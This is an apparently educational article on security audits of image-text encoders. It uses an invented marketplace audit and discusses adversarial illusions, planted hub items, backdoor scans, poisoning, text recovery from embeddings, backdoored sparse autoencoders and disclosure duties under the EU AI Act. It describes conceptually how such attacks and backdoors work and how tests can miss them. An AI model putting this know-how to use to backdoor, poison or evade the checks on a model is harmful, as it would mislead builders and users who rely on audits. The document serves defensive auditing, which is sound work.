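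The best strengthened version of ToxicTextCLIP raised the attack's success rate on its original test from 7.5% to 21.5%. But when the triggered text was used to rerank results, the target came first less often than without the trigger. A higher score on an attack's original test can therefore be a poor guide to the danger in other products.

All these checkpoints use one architecture, CLIP ViT-B/32, and most of the tests use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The search and selection results also depend on which other pictures are available. The study shows that the interface can make an enormous difference, but its percentages may not apply to a larger encoder or a real catalogue.

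### A worked audit for product search

Suppose a company called Fernhill runs a marketplace for second-hand goods and wants customers to be able to search by text or photograph. It has found a promising encoder on a model-sharing site, which an unfamiliar provider fine-tuned from SigLIP 2. Ana, an engineer at Fernhill, has two weeks to audit it. The company and its results are invented.

Ana first checks where the encoder came from. She computes the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and it matches the one on the provider's website. This shows she has the file the provider released, but not that the provider is honest. The provider names the original checkpoint but says nothing about the data used for fine-tuning, so she also downloads Google's SigLIP 2 for comparison.

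Next Ana looks for collisions in Fernhill's own listings, using the same idea as MultiMon. She finds pairs of photographs that the new encoder rates above 0.95 in similarity and DINOv2 rates below 0.6. Staff examine 300 pairs and decide that the difference would matter to a customer in 41 of them. Some pair a left-handed golf club with a right-handed one, and others pair a child's car seat with a doll's. A small classifier trained on the embeddings separates the car seats well but does no better than guessing on the golf clubs. Ana adds the classifier for car seats and asks sellers of golf clubs to state which hand they are for. She may still have missed pairs that both encoders confuse.

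Fernhill compresses every uploaded photograph and rejects any whose embedding is unstable under small edits. Ana ignores these defences in her first attack and gets 4% of altered photographs into the wrong search results, just under her limit of 5%. She then includes the compression and the stability check in the optimisation, and the success rate rises to 71%. She has to record the 71% in the audit, since a seller can download the encoder and run the same attack. Ana adds a check by an unrelated image classifier and repeats the attack against both models together.

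She then scans for backdoors. A detector finds no small patch that makes the image encoder give unrelated photographs similar embeddings. She also tests the text encoder, because customers type their searches. She adds every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, to 100 common queries and measures how far each query's embedding moves, then repeats the test on Google's version. No token stands out. This test might reveal a single-token trigger, but it could easily miss a combination of tokens, and some backdoors may be undetectable even to someone who has the weights.

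For the planted-item test, Ana adds hubs to a copy of the index. She builds them from one set of past searches and tests them on another. A correction for hubs removes the general-purpose ones, but an advertisement for phone cases still comes first in 60% of searches for pushchairs, so the encoder fails the test. Fernhill decides to show new listings only in searches within their own category, using the unrelated classifier to check the category, and Ana repeats the test with new hubs.

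Fernhill's lawyers had hoped to call the stored vectors of customers' searches anonymous. Ana tries to recover 1,000 searches from their vectors and gets 380 exactly right, including some that contain names and addresses. No change to the encoder would make the vectors anonymous without damaging search, so Fernhill drops the claim and gives the vectors the same protection as the original text.

Finally, Ana repeats the tests on the finished product. Fernhill has fine-tuned the encoder, and fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor. It has also added a category classifier from a contractor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor in the layers after an unmodified encoder, hidden among random changes to the weights. The classifier could therefore contain a backdoor even if the encoder is clean. Ana also runs 3,000 randomly chosen customer searches, and none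 returns a prohibited item.

### What 3,000 passes prove

Suppose that the true failure rate is *p* and that the tests are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* tests is $(1-p)^n$. If *p* is 0.1%, the probability of 3,000 passes in a row is

$$0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. Ana can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For large *n*, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

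| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

A single failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Even 0.1% may be too high for a large service, since a marketplace with a million searches a day could have up to 1,000 failures daily.

The limit applies only to searches like those in the sample. If Fernhill opens in another country or adds a category, Ana needs a new sample. She also learns less from repeated searches for the same popular item than from searches for different things, so 3,000 similar searches count as fewer than 3,000 independent ones.

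An overall rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If one search in 500 concerns knives, a random sample of 3,000 contains about six knife searches. If none of those six fails, Ana can conclude only that the failure rate for knife searches is below about 39%. She would have to sample knife searches separately to get a useful limit.

Ana can't use random tests to estimate how an encoder will handle inputs that an attacker chooses. BadTextTower responds to one of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. Even if each of her 3,000 searches contained a different random one, she would have less than a 1% chance of including the trigger. She could test every four-letter string, but an eight-letter trigger would be one of about 209 billion. Casper and colleagues likewise argue that if an auditor can only query a system, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything without further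 assumptions. Ana's 0.1% figure assumes that future searches will resemble past ones, and an attacker has good reason to submit searches that don't.

Attack tests have a similar limit. If an attack fails on 100 randomly chosen photographs, its success rate on similar photographs is probably below 3%, but a stronger attack could still succeed.

If Ana changes the product after a failure, she needs new test cases. Otherwise she may have fixed only the examples she already knew about.

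### Inspecting the encoder's internal features

Because testing can't cover every input, auditors would also like to know what the encoder has learned. A single number inside an encoder often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It approximates an internal vector *x* as a sum of a few components from a large collection:

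$$x=\sum_j a_j v_j+b+e$$

Here $v_j$ is a fixed direction for component *j*, $a_j$ is the component's strength in this image (usually zero), *b* is a constant and *e* is the part left unexplained. Researchers look at the images that activate a component most strongly and try to work out what those images have in common.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained sparse autoencoders on several CLIP models. To estimate how much a component contributes to the image-text score *y*, they multiplied its strength by the gradient:

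$$a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

One audit flagged a component if it contributed far more to a confident wrong answer than it normally did for that class. Examining the images by eye then revealed more than 220 failure cases. The causes included words with several meanings, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the images, and objects that often appear together.

Researchers inspected a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, built on the image vectors of a medical CLIP model. One component responded to a red tint, which the classifier treated as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. This finding led them to test the classifier on pictures with the amount of red changed, and its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. Retraining the classifier with random changes along the red direction reduced the drop in accuracy from 20.6 points to 5.1.

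However, much of the encoder remained unexplained. Most of the 17,455 components analysed in the larger ViT-L/14 model had low clarity, meaning that the images that activated them had little obvious in common. The most strongly active components tended to be clearer. The analysis covered only the last layer. A different CLIP model assigned the labels, so its mistakes could affect them.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, turned up 12,000 components in one layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and found that 1,322 had a concentrated effect on the model's choice of words for an image. About 100 of these could push the model entirely towards one word. The rest of the 12,000 had little visible effect or affected many words. Each patch vector, the kind of vector chatbots use, typically activated 300 to 700 components, whereas each word in a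 small language model activated 20 to 50, so an auditor has much more to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that changing components in CLIP's image encoder changed the answers of the chatbot LLaVA, so these internal features matter to products.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder has captured the content of the images. In one test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder left only 1.3% of the variation in a vision model's vectors unexplained, but a single direction accounted for 96.2% of the total variation. The autoencoder left 34% of the variation in content unexplained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, on language models, autoencoders with parts frozen at random values did as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. The same may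 not be true of image encoders, but auditors should compare their results with a random baseline before trusting the labels.

#### Checking concepts with SemanticLens

SemanticLens is a related method that uses one model to describe the parts of another. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collected the images that most activated each neuron, embedded them with CLIP and averaged the embeddings. An auditor can then search the neurons by typing a description such as "watermark".

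1. List concepts that the model should use for a class, and others that it should not.
2. Compare these with the neurons that contribute most to the model's decisions.
3. Show the model pictures that contain only the unwanted concepts.

An ImageNet classifier recognized the class "ox" by horns and fur, but also by palm trees, carts and Indian people. Pictures with just one of these unwanted concepts rarely fooled it, but when pictures combined all three, "ox" was among its five highest-scoring classes more than half the time. The researchers checked 26 other classes and found unwanted or background concepts in every one, including snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

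Removing a neuron associated with a shortcut may not remove the shortcut. In another melanoma classifier, researchers switched off 40 of 512 neurons linked to features such as rulers, plasters and red skin, but adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by over 20%. Retraining the model with altered pictures worked much better.

These experiments used classifiers, and the researchers found vision transformers harder to interpret than convolutional networks. Using SemanticLens to audit CLIP would also be partly circular, because it would use one CLIP model to interpret another that may have the same blind spots.

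#### Looking for backdoors inside a model

None of these studies of vision models looked for a planted backdoor. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs may have no component for a trigger that never appears in them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) had more success by comparing a small language model before and after someone planted a backdoor. The backdoor appeared as a shift in direction rather than a separate component, and an autoencoder trained on the differences between the two models isolated it best. This suggests that Ana should compare her encoder with Google's version instead of inspecting it alone, but none of these studies shows that the method works on encoders.

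Auditors also need to check where their inspection tools came from. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered autoencoders so that an unmodified language model inserted unwanted code when run with one in place. An auditor who only reads the autoencoder's components faces less danger than a builder who uses it to steer the product, but a malicious autoencoder could still give the auditor misleading results.

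### What auditors can test with different access

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. Black-box access is the query access described earlier for attackers. White-box access includes reading the model's weights and fine-tuning it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the provider made the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results. The table applies the black-box and white-box levels to encoders.

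| Test | Through an API | With full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Collision search | Yes | Yes |
| Illusions and hubs | By transfer or many queries | Directly, with gradients |
| Recovering text from vectors | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger scan | Mostly known triggers | Search for unknown patches too |
| Swapping encoders | No | Yes, with a clean version |
| Sparse autoencoders | Only on the vectors returned | On any layer |
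| Effects of fine-tuning | Only if the provider offers it | Yes |
| Examination of training data | No | No |

An API that returns embeddings is more useful to an auditor than one that returns only a label, because it gives the exact vectors that the product will use. But a failed attack through an API is weak evidence of safety. The hybrid attack on Amazon's Titan took about 18,000 queries per image, so an auditor limited to 1,000 might wrongly conclude that Titan was robust.

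Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have white-box access even when customers will only get API access. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and notes that black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor with the weights might examine a different version from the one customers use, or miss the effects of the provider's image processing. The two papers are compatible, since an auditor can use the weights to find attacks and the API to check that they work on the live service. The provider can also change the model behind an API, so the builder should keep a fixed set of inputs and regularly check whether their vectors have changed.

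Auditors can sometimes have full access to an encoder without receiving a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run their own tests on the provider's computers, remotely or in a secure room on site, with confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Remote access needs careful design, because some internal outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

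Open checkpoints often come without training records. Ana can examine every weight in her encoder and still not know whether the provider fine-tuned it on images containing a trigger. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) considers defenders with even less access, who build products on a frozen CLIP encoder but cannot see its weights or gradients and have no clean validation data.

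### Who should carry out the audit

Providers have the most complete access and can fix an encoder before anyone builds on it. They can also search the training data for poisoned examples, which outsiders usually can't. However, they have an interest in a favourable result. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that developers did most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves and chose which methods and results to disclose. The researchers also argue that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit outsiders' access. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

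A provider also can't know every product that will use the encoder. Fernhill knows that customers care about left-handed golf clubs and that strangers can add photographs to its index. It will lose money if search fails, so it has a reason to look for problems. But a small company may have nobody who can design an attack that adapts to its defences, and it may be under pressure to launch.

Outside auditors can bring specialist skills and test many encoders in the same way. They aren't necessarily independent, because a provider that pays for the audit may also choose the auditor and the scope. US law restricts such conflicts of interest in financial auditing, and regulators enforce it. Outside audits of encoders need similar protection, and the auditors should report who paid them, what access they had and which requests the provider refused.

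For a widely used checkpoint, it makes sense for the provider to examine the training data and for an independent group to scan the weights and repeat the provider's main tests, so that thousands of builders don't each have to do the same work. Each builder would still have to test its own finished product, because an outside auditor would need Fernhill's listings, searches and upload software to find out whether a planted photograph will reach the top of Fernhill's results.

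## What providers should tell downstream builders

Only the provider can tell builders which images an encoder learned from and who altered it before its release, because builders can't work this out even from the full weights. A safety document should include this information, along with results that builders could measure themselves, such as how often an attack succeeds, so that thousands of them don't have to repeat the same test.

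### What the document should contain

Poisoned training data may leave no detectable trace in the weights, so the provider should say where and when it got the data, how it filtered them and whether outsiders could add to them. The filtering also matters to content moderation companies, because an encoder trained without violent pictures may be worse at recognising violence.

Providers should name any parent checkpoint, including its exact version, and state which parts they trained further. If someone later finds a backdoor in the parent, builders can tell whether they need to act.

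The provider should also publish a hash of each file. But if the hash is stored beside the file, someone who takes over the account can replace both. A digital signature prevents this as long as the provider keeps the signing key elsewhere.

The hash and signature should cover the loading code as well as the weights, because a builder who checks only the weights could still run unchecked code. Mistral distributes its encoder in the safetensors format, which stores only numbers and can't run a program. However, its loading instructions turn on the `trust_remote_code` setting, which lets the software download and run Python code from the model's repository. The instructions for Jina AI's *jina-clip-v2*, another image-text encoder, do the same.

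The encoder can also change after the builder has checked it. According to Intel's *Supported Models*, Intel's software for running encoders converts Alibaba's Qwen text encoders to 8-bit numbers on first use and adds an instruction to every query. The hash of the original file doesn't identify the converted version, and the two may give slightly different vectors.

Providers should report each attack result with the deployment interface, the attacker's access, the perturbation bound, the attack's settings, the number of inputs and the date. "Tested for backdoors" means little without the interface, because the same checkpoint can fail completely when used as a classifier and pass when used for search.

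Alongside the result, providers should also state how the software fits each picture to the encoder's input size. *Clipstral* tried squashing pictures into a square, cropping them to a central square, and keeping their original proportions, then used whichever method scored best on each dataset. The choice matters for security because a central square crop of a 16:9 photograph discards 44% of it, so a content filter that crops this way never examines the sides.

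Some known failures come from limits on the input. Meta's PE-Core-L accepts at most 32 tokens of text, and several other encoders stop at 64 or 77. If a marketplace used PE-Core-L to screen sellers' descriptions, the model would ignore any text past the limit. PE-Core-L is also less accurate outside English. In searches between images and captions, it ranked the right item first 57.4% of the time in English but 11.6% on average in 35 other languages.

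Builders also need to know how much someone could learn from stolen vectors. The provider can run an inversion attack once and publish the share of texts recovered, along with advice on how to protect the index.

A list of excluded uses should give a reason for each. "Do not use for moderation, because pixel changes of 4/255 defeat the encoder" is more helpful than "do not use for moderation", since the reason also warns builders of similar products that the provider hadn't considered.

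Finally, builders need notice of changes, since a new version usually means embedding their whole collection again. At the prices Zhang and colleagues recorded, re-embedding 100 million photographs would cost $6,000 with Amazon's service and $250,000 with Google's. Builders would also have to reset their thresholds and repeat their audits. Providers should therefore keep the old version running alongside the new one for a while. They can't recall an open checkpoint that people have already downloaded, but they can keep a public page of security notices.

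### A filled-in example

The following document is invented. Calder, an imaginary company, has fine-tuned an encoder on product photographs.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Calder-Embed 2.1, March 2026. Signed hashes cover the weights and the loading code. |
| Parent | Google's SigLIP 2 So400m, exact revision given. Calder trained both encoders further. |
| Data | 12 million photographs and captions from four shopping sites, 2023–2025. Calder removed duplicates and sexual images. Sellers wrote the captions, and nobody checked them for poisoning. |
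| Illusions | Image-text score, full access, 8/255, 5,000 steps: 96 of 100 photographs took the attacker's label (February 2026). |
| Hubs | Text search, full access, 16/255: one planted picture among 50,000 came first in 71% of 10,000 new searches (February 2026). |
| Backdoors | Image encoder: a scan for small patches found none. Text encoder: not tested. |
| Patch vectors for chatbots | Not tested. |
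| Known failures | Confuses left-handed and right-handed goods. Written words overrode the object in 38 of 100 test pictures. Ignores text after 64 tokens. |
| Stored vectors | An attack recovered 41% of 1,000 short searches exactly. Protect vectors like the original text. |
| Excluded uses | Blocking illegal material without a second check, because illusions usually succeed. |
| Changes | Security notices by email. Old versions stay available for 18 months after a replacement. |

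Most of the attack results are bad, but having them would have saved Ana, the engineer in the earlier audit, a lot of time. She would have known before testing that her search engine needed protection against hubs and that the text encoder needed more attention than the image encoder.

The data entry would also give her a reason to worry. At the poisoning rate that worked for Bansal and colleagues, 300 false listings among Calder's 12 million would be enough, and anyone with a seller's account could have posted them. The number may differ for fine-tuning, but she could at least ask Calder how many listings came from each seller.

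### Model cards, datasheets and bills of materials

Three existing formats cover parts of this document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training and test data, performance and ethical concerns. They particularly wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide poor performance for some groups.

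Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a similar document for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. A provider that can't publish its training data could still publish a datasheet.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and software. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find products that contain a faulty component. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main standards for such lists, both have fields for AI models. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular checkpoint, a company with complete lists could search them for every product built on it. With model cards alone, somebody would have to read each card and might miss models whose cards didn't name the checkpoint they were built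 from.

None of the three formats guarantees useful security information. A provider can complete a model card without testing the model against any attack, and a bill of materials identifies a component without showing how well it resists attacks.

Providers also leave many sections blank. Weixin Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 Hugging Face model cards in *What's documented in AI?* Providers completed the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. A builder would expect to find known failures and attack tests in the limitations and evaluation sections. The study covered all kinds of models, so the figures for encoders may differ. A completed section can also be vague or wrong.

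### What current providers report

OpenAI's 2021 *Model Card* for CLIP is unusually explicit about what the model should not be used for. It excludes "any deployed use case", commercial or not. It recommends against image search, even in a controlled setting, unless the builder has thoroughly tested the model on the classes they plan to use. It rules out surveillance and facial recognition regardless of performance.

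Those exclusions have not kept CLIP out of other systems, including the chatbot LLaVA and the robot navigator LM-Nav. Hugging Face counted 6,420,782 downloads of this checkpoint in one month. Automated downloads and research account for an unknown share, so the figure doesn't measure how many products violate the restriction. A ban on all deployment also does little to help builders tell fairly safe uses from dangerous ones.

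The table compares OpenAI's card with the main text of Mistral's technical report from November 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI, CLIP | *Clipstral* |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages and existing collections such as YFCC100M, from sites with policies against excessively violent and adult images | About 7.6 billion image-text pairs from unnamed sources, plus 48 million public and 8.8 million curated video clips |
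| Parent checkpoints | None named | Two internal Mistral models |
| Hashes or signatures | None | None |
| Attack tests | None | None |
| Known failures | Counting, fine distinctions between classes, differences by race and gender | Small details in large pictures, long videos |
| Risk from stored vectors | Not covered | Not covered |
| Excluded uses | All deployment, languages other than English | None, though documents and code are unsupported |
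| Notice of changes | None, but has a feedback form | None |

OpenAI describes its data more usefully than Mistral does, warning that the images over-represent developed countries and younger, male internet users. OpenAI also sorted photographs of people into categories that included crimes and animals, and found significant differences by race and gender. Those differences changed with the set of categories, so a builder who writes new categories can't rely on OpenAI's results.

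Mistral gives more precise evidence that the encoder misses small details. Its researchers took 191 photographs, averaging 2,246 × 1,583 pixels, and wrote captions that differed only in a small detail, such as the colour of distant statues. The encoder scored 40.3%, compared with 36.0% for guessing and 98.6% for people. Cropping each photograph to the relevant detail raised the encoder's score to 67.5%. A builder whose product has to spot small objects can learn from this that cropping the pictures first helps but may not be enough.

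Other providers document some of what a builder needs. NVIDIA names both parent models of its document encoder, but its description of the data as "public datasets" is too broad to help anyone assess poisoning risk. The contents list of *ModernVBERT-embed*, the model card for a small image-text encoder, has headings for an overview, usage, evaluation, licence and citation, but none for limitations or security.

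MBZUAI reports scores for a named revision of its *Omni-Embed-Mini-0.9B* model, and the model's loading code requests the same revision. This is good practice because the main version of a repository can change at any time. However, the software also downloads a Qwen model of about 1.7 GB on first use to build part of the encoder, so a builder should record that model's version too.

Hugging Face also runs its own checks. In the file list for OpenSearch-AI's *Ops-MM-embedding-v1-7B*, "Safe" beside a file means that Hugging Face's scanners found nothing malicious in it, and "verified" beside the latest change means that Hugging Face has checked the signature on that change. Neither check covers how the model behaves, so a backdoored encoder could carry both labels.

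A copied model card can also mislead builders. On Hugging Face, another account's repository has a model card with the same text about intended uses as OpenAI's. Because anyone can copy a card and attach it to altered weights, providers should include a signed hash of the weights in the card.

The term "model card" can also mean a product page. The page for Mistral's *Codestral Embed* (2025), a hosted encoder for program code, gives its version, price, features and maximum input length. Those details help a customer choose a service, but they don't help with an audit.

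### A filter whose categories were secret

Stable Diffusion's safety filter shows what can happen when builders don't know what a component does. It was released with the image generator in 2022, and other developers could include it in their own products. Rando, Paleka and colleagues examined it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

The filter embeds each generated picture with CLIP and compares the result with the stored embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. Let *v* be the picture's embedding, $c_k$ that of the *k*-th concept and $\theta_k$ its threshold. The filter blocks the picture if, for any concept,

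$$\cos(v,c_k)>\theta_k-a$$

The adjustment *a* is normally 0. It rises to 0.01 if the picture also resembles one of three further concepts, which concern children. With a threshold of 0.20, for example, a picture that scores 0.195 would normally pass, but not if it also resembled one of these concepts.

The developers published the concepts' embeddings but not their names. Rando and colleagues recovered the names by embedding many words and looking for close matches. They found that the filter targeted sexual content and ignored violence and gore. Someone building an app for children could easily have assumed that a "safety filter" covered those too.

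Publishing the list might have helped people get around the filter, but hiding it offered little protection because anyone could download CLIP and repeat the matching. Hiding it also left builders with no simple way to learn that they needed a second filter for violence.

### OWASP's guidance on embeddings

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. "Vector and embedding weaknesses" is ninth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and was eighth in 2025. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition reflects the growing use of AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation.

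SecureLayer7's *What are vector and embedding weaknesses?* summarises the 2025 entry. It covers three dangers: attackers can reconstruct text from embeddings, a shared database can leak one customer's data to another, and planted documents can mislead the language model. Recommended defences include separating customers' vectors, controlling access to them, checking where documents come from and treating search results as untrusted.

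Builders can take all these precautions without help from the provider, and they should. But the precautions protect the database rather than the encoder. They wouldn't stop a seller with a valid account from uploading a hub, or a backdoored text encoder from changing the results. OWASP lists supply chain risks (fourth) and data and model poisoning (fifth) separately, so a builder who reads only the entry on embeddings would miss both. A photo search engine without a language model falls outside the list's scope, although it faces many of the same attacks.

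### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give companies that plan to build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Most encoders probably fall outside this requirement.

Annex XII sets the minimum that providers must disclose. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type, origin and selection of the training data. It also covers the format and maximum size of inputs, so a provider would have to state a limit of 32 tokens. Annex XII does not mention attack tests, backdoors, parent checkpoints or file hashes.

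The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. CLIP arguably fits, since it can classify, search and filter without retraining. But under the narrower rule of thumb in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An encoder that produces only vectors doesn't meet the second condition.

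Some encoders could still qualify, because the guidelines allow for exceptional models that fail this test but are general enough anyway. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. A provider of a very capable encoder therefore can't rule out that Article 53 applies.

Article 25(4) covers suppliers of components for high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants. The supplier and the company that makes the system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could cover everything in the Calder document. The requirement doesn't apply to components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

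The result depends on both the licence and the type of model.

| Encoder | Documentation under Article 53 | Agreement under Article 25(4), if used in a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, not general-purpose | Not required | Not required |
| Closed, not general-purpose | Not required | Required |
| Open-source, general-purpose | Not required, unless the model poses systemic risk | Required |
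| Closed, general-purpose | Required | Required |

Most of the free checkpoints that builders download are probably in the top row. The Act's introduction encourages their developers to publish model cards and datasheets but doesn't require them to. Yet Article 15 requires anyone who builds a high-risk system to protect it, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. A company that builds such a system on an open encoder therefore has to deal with these threats even if the encoder's provider tells it nothing.

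Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties for high-risk systems, which include Articles 15 and 25, were due to apply in August 2026 for most uses. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026) explains. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws regulate.

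### Objections to disclosure

Publishing attack results for an open checkpoint gives attackers little help, because they already have the weights and can run the same tests. Naming the parent of a closed encoder could help them more. Illusions transfer best between related encoders, so an attacker who knew the parent would know which surrogate to use.

Even then, secrecy offers limited protection, since most of Nie and colleagues' attacks on ten commercial models succeeded without any information about the models' parents. A provider could share the parent's name with customers in confidence and publish everything else. Delaying publication of a newly discovered backdoor's trigger until builders have had time to replace the encoder also makes sense, as long as the provider warns them immediately that the backdoor exists.

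Security scores can go out of date because a failed attack becomes less informative as better methods appear. A document based on an older attack would have made those ten commercial models look much safer than they were. But an attack that succeeds on a fixed checkpoint today will still succeed next year. Providers should therefore date every test and present the success rate as the least that an attacker can achieve.

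Volunteers who release open models may not have time for any of this, though much of it is quick. They already know the parent checkpoint and the data sources, and computing a hash takes minutes. A basic illusion test on 100 photographs with 7,500 steps each needs 750,000 forward and backward passes through the encoder. This takes a little over two hours on one processor if CLIP processes an image in 3.4 milliseconds and the backward pass takes about twice as long. Designing a test for a particular defence takes far more skill, but an author who can't do it can still usefully report "not tested". Large companies have less excuse for skipping such tests, which take very little compute compared with training an encoder.

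The most serious objection is that a long document can create false confidence. A builder may see a page of results and skip the audit, even if the provider tested other interfaces or an earlier version of the encoder, or the builder has since fine-tuned it. Putting "not tested" beside the results, as in Calder's document, should make the gaps harder to overlook, but only for builders who read the document.

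A dishonest provider can also invent the results. A signature would show who made the claims but not whether they are true. When the weights are available, a builder can at least repeat one of the listed attacks with the same settings. If Calder reports that 96 of 100 illusions succeeded and Ana gets a similar number, she has some reason to trust Calder's other measurements, though she still can't check its claims about its training data.
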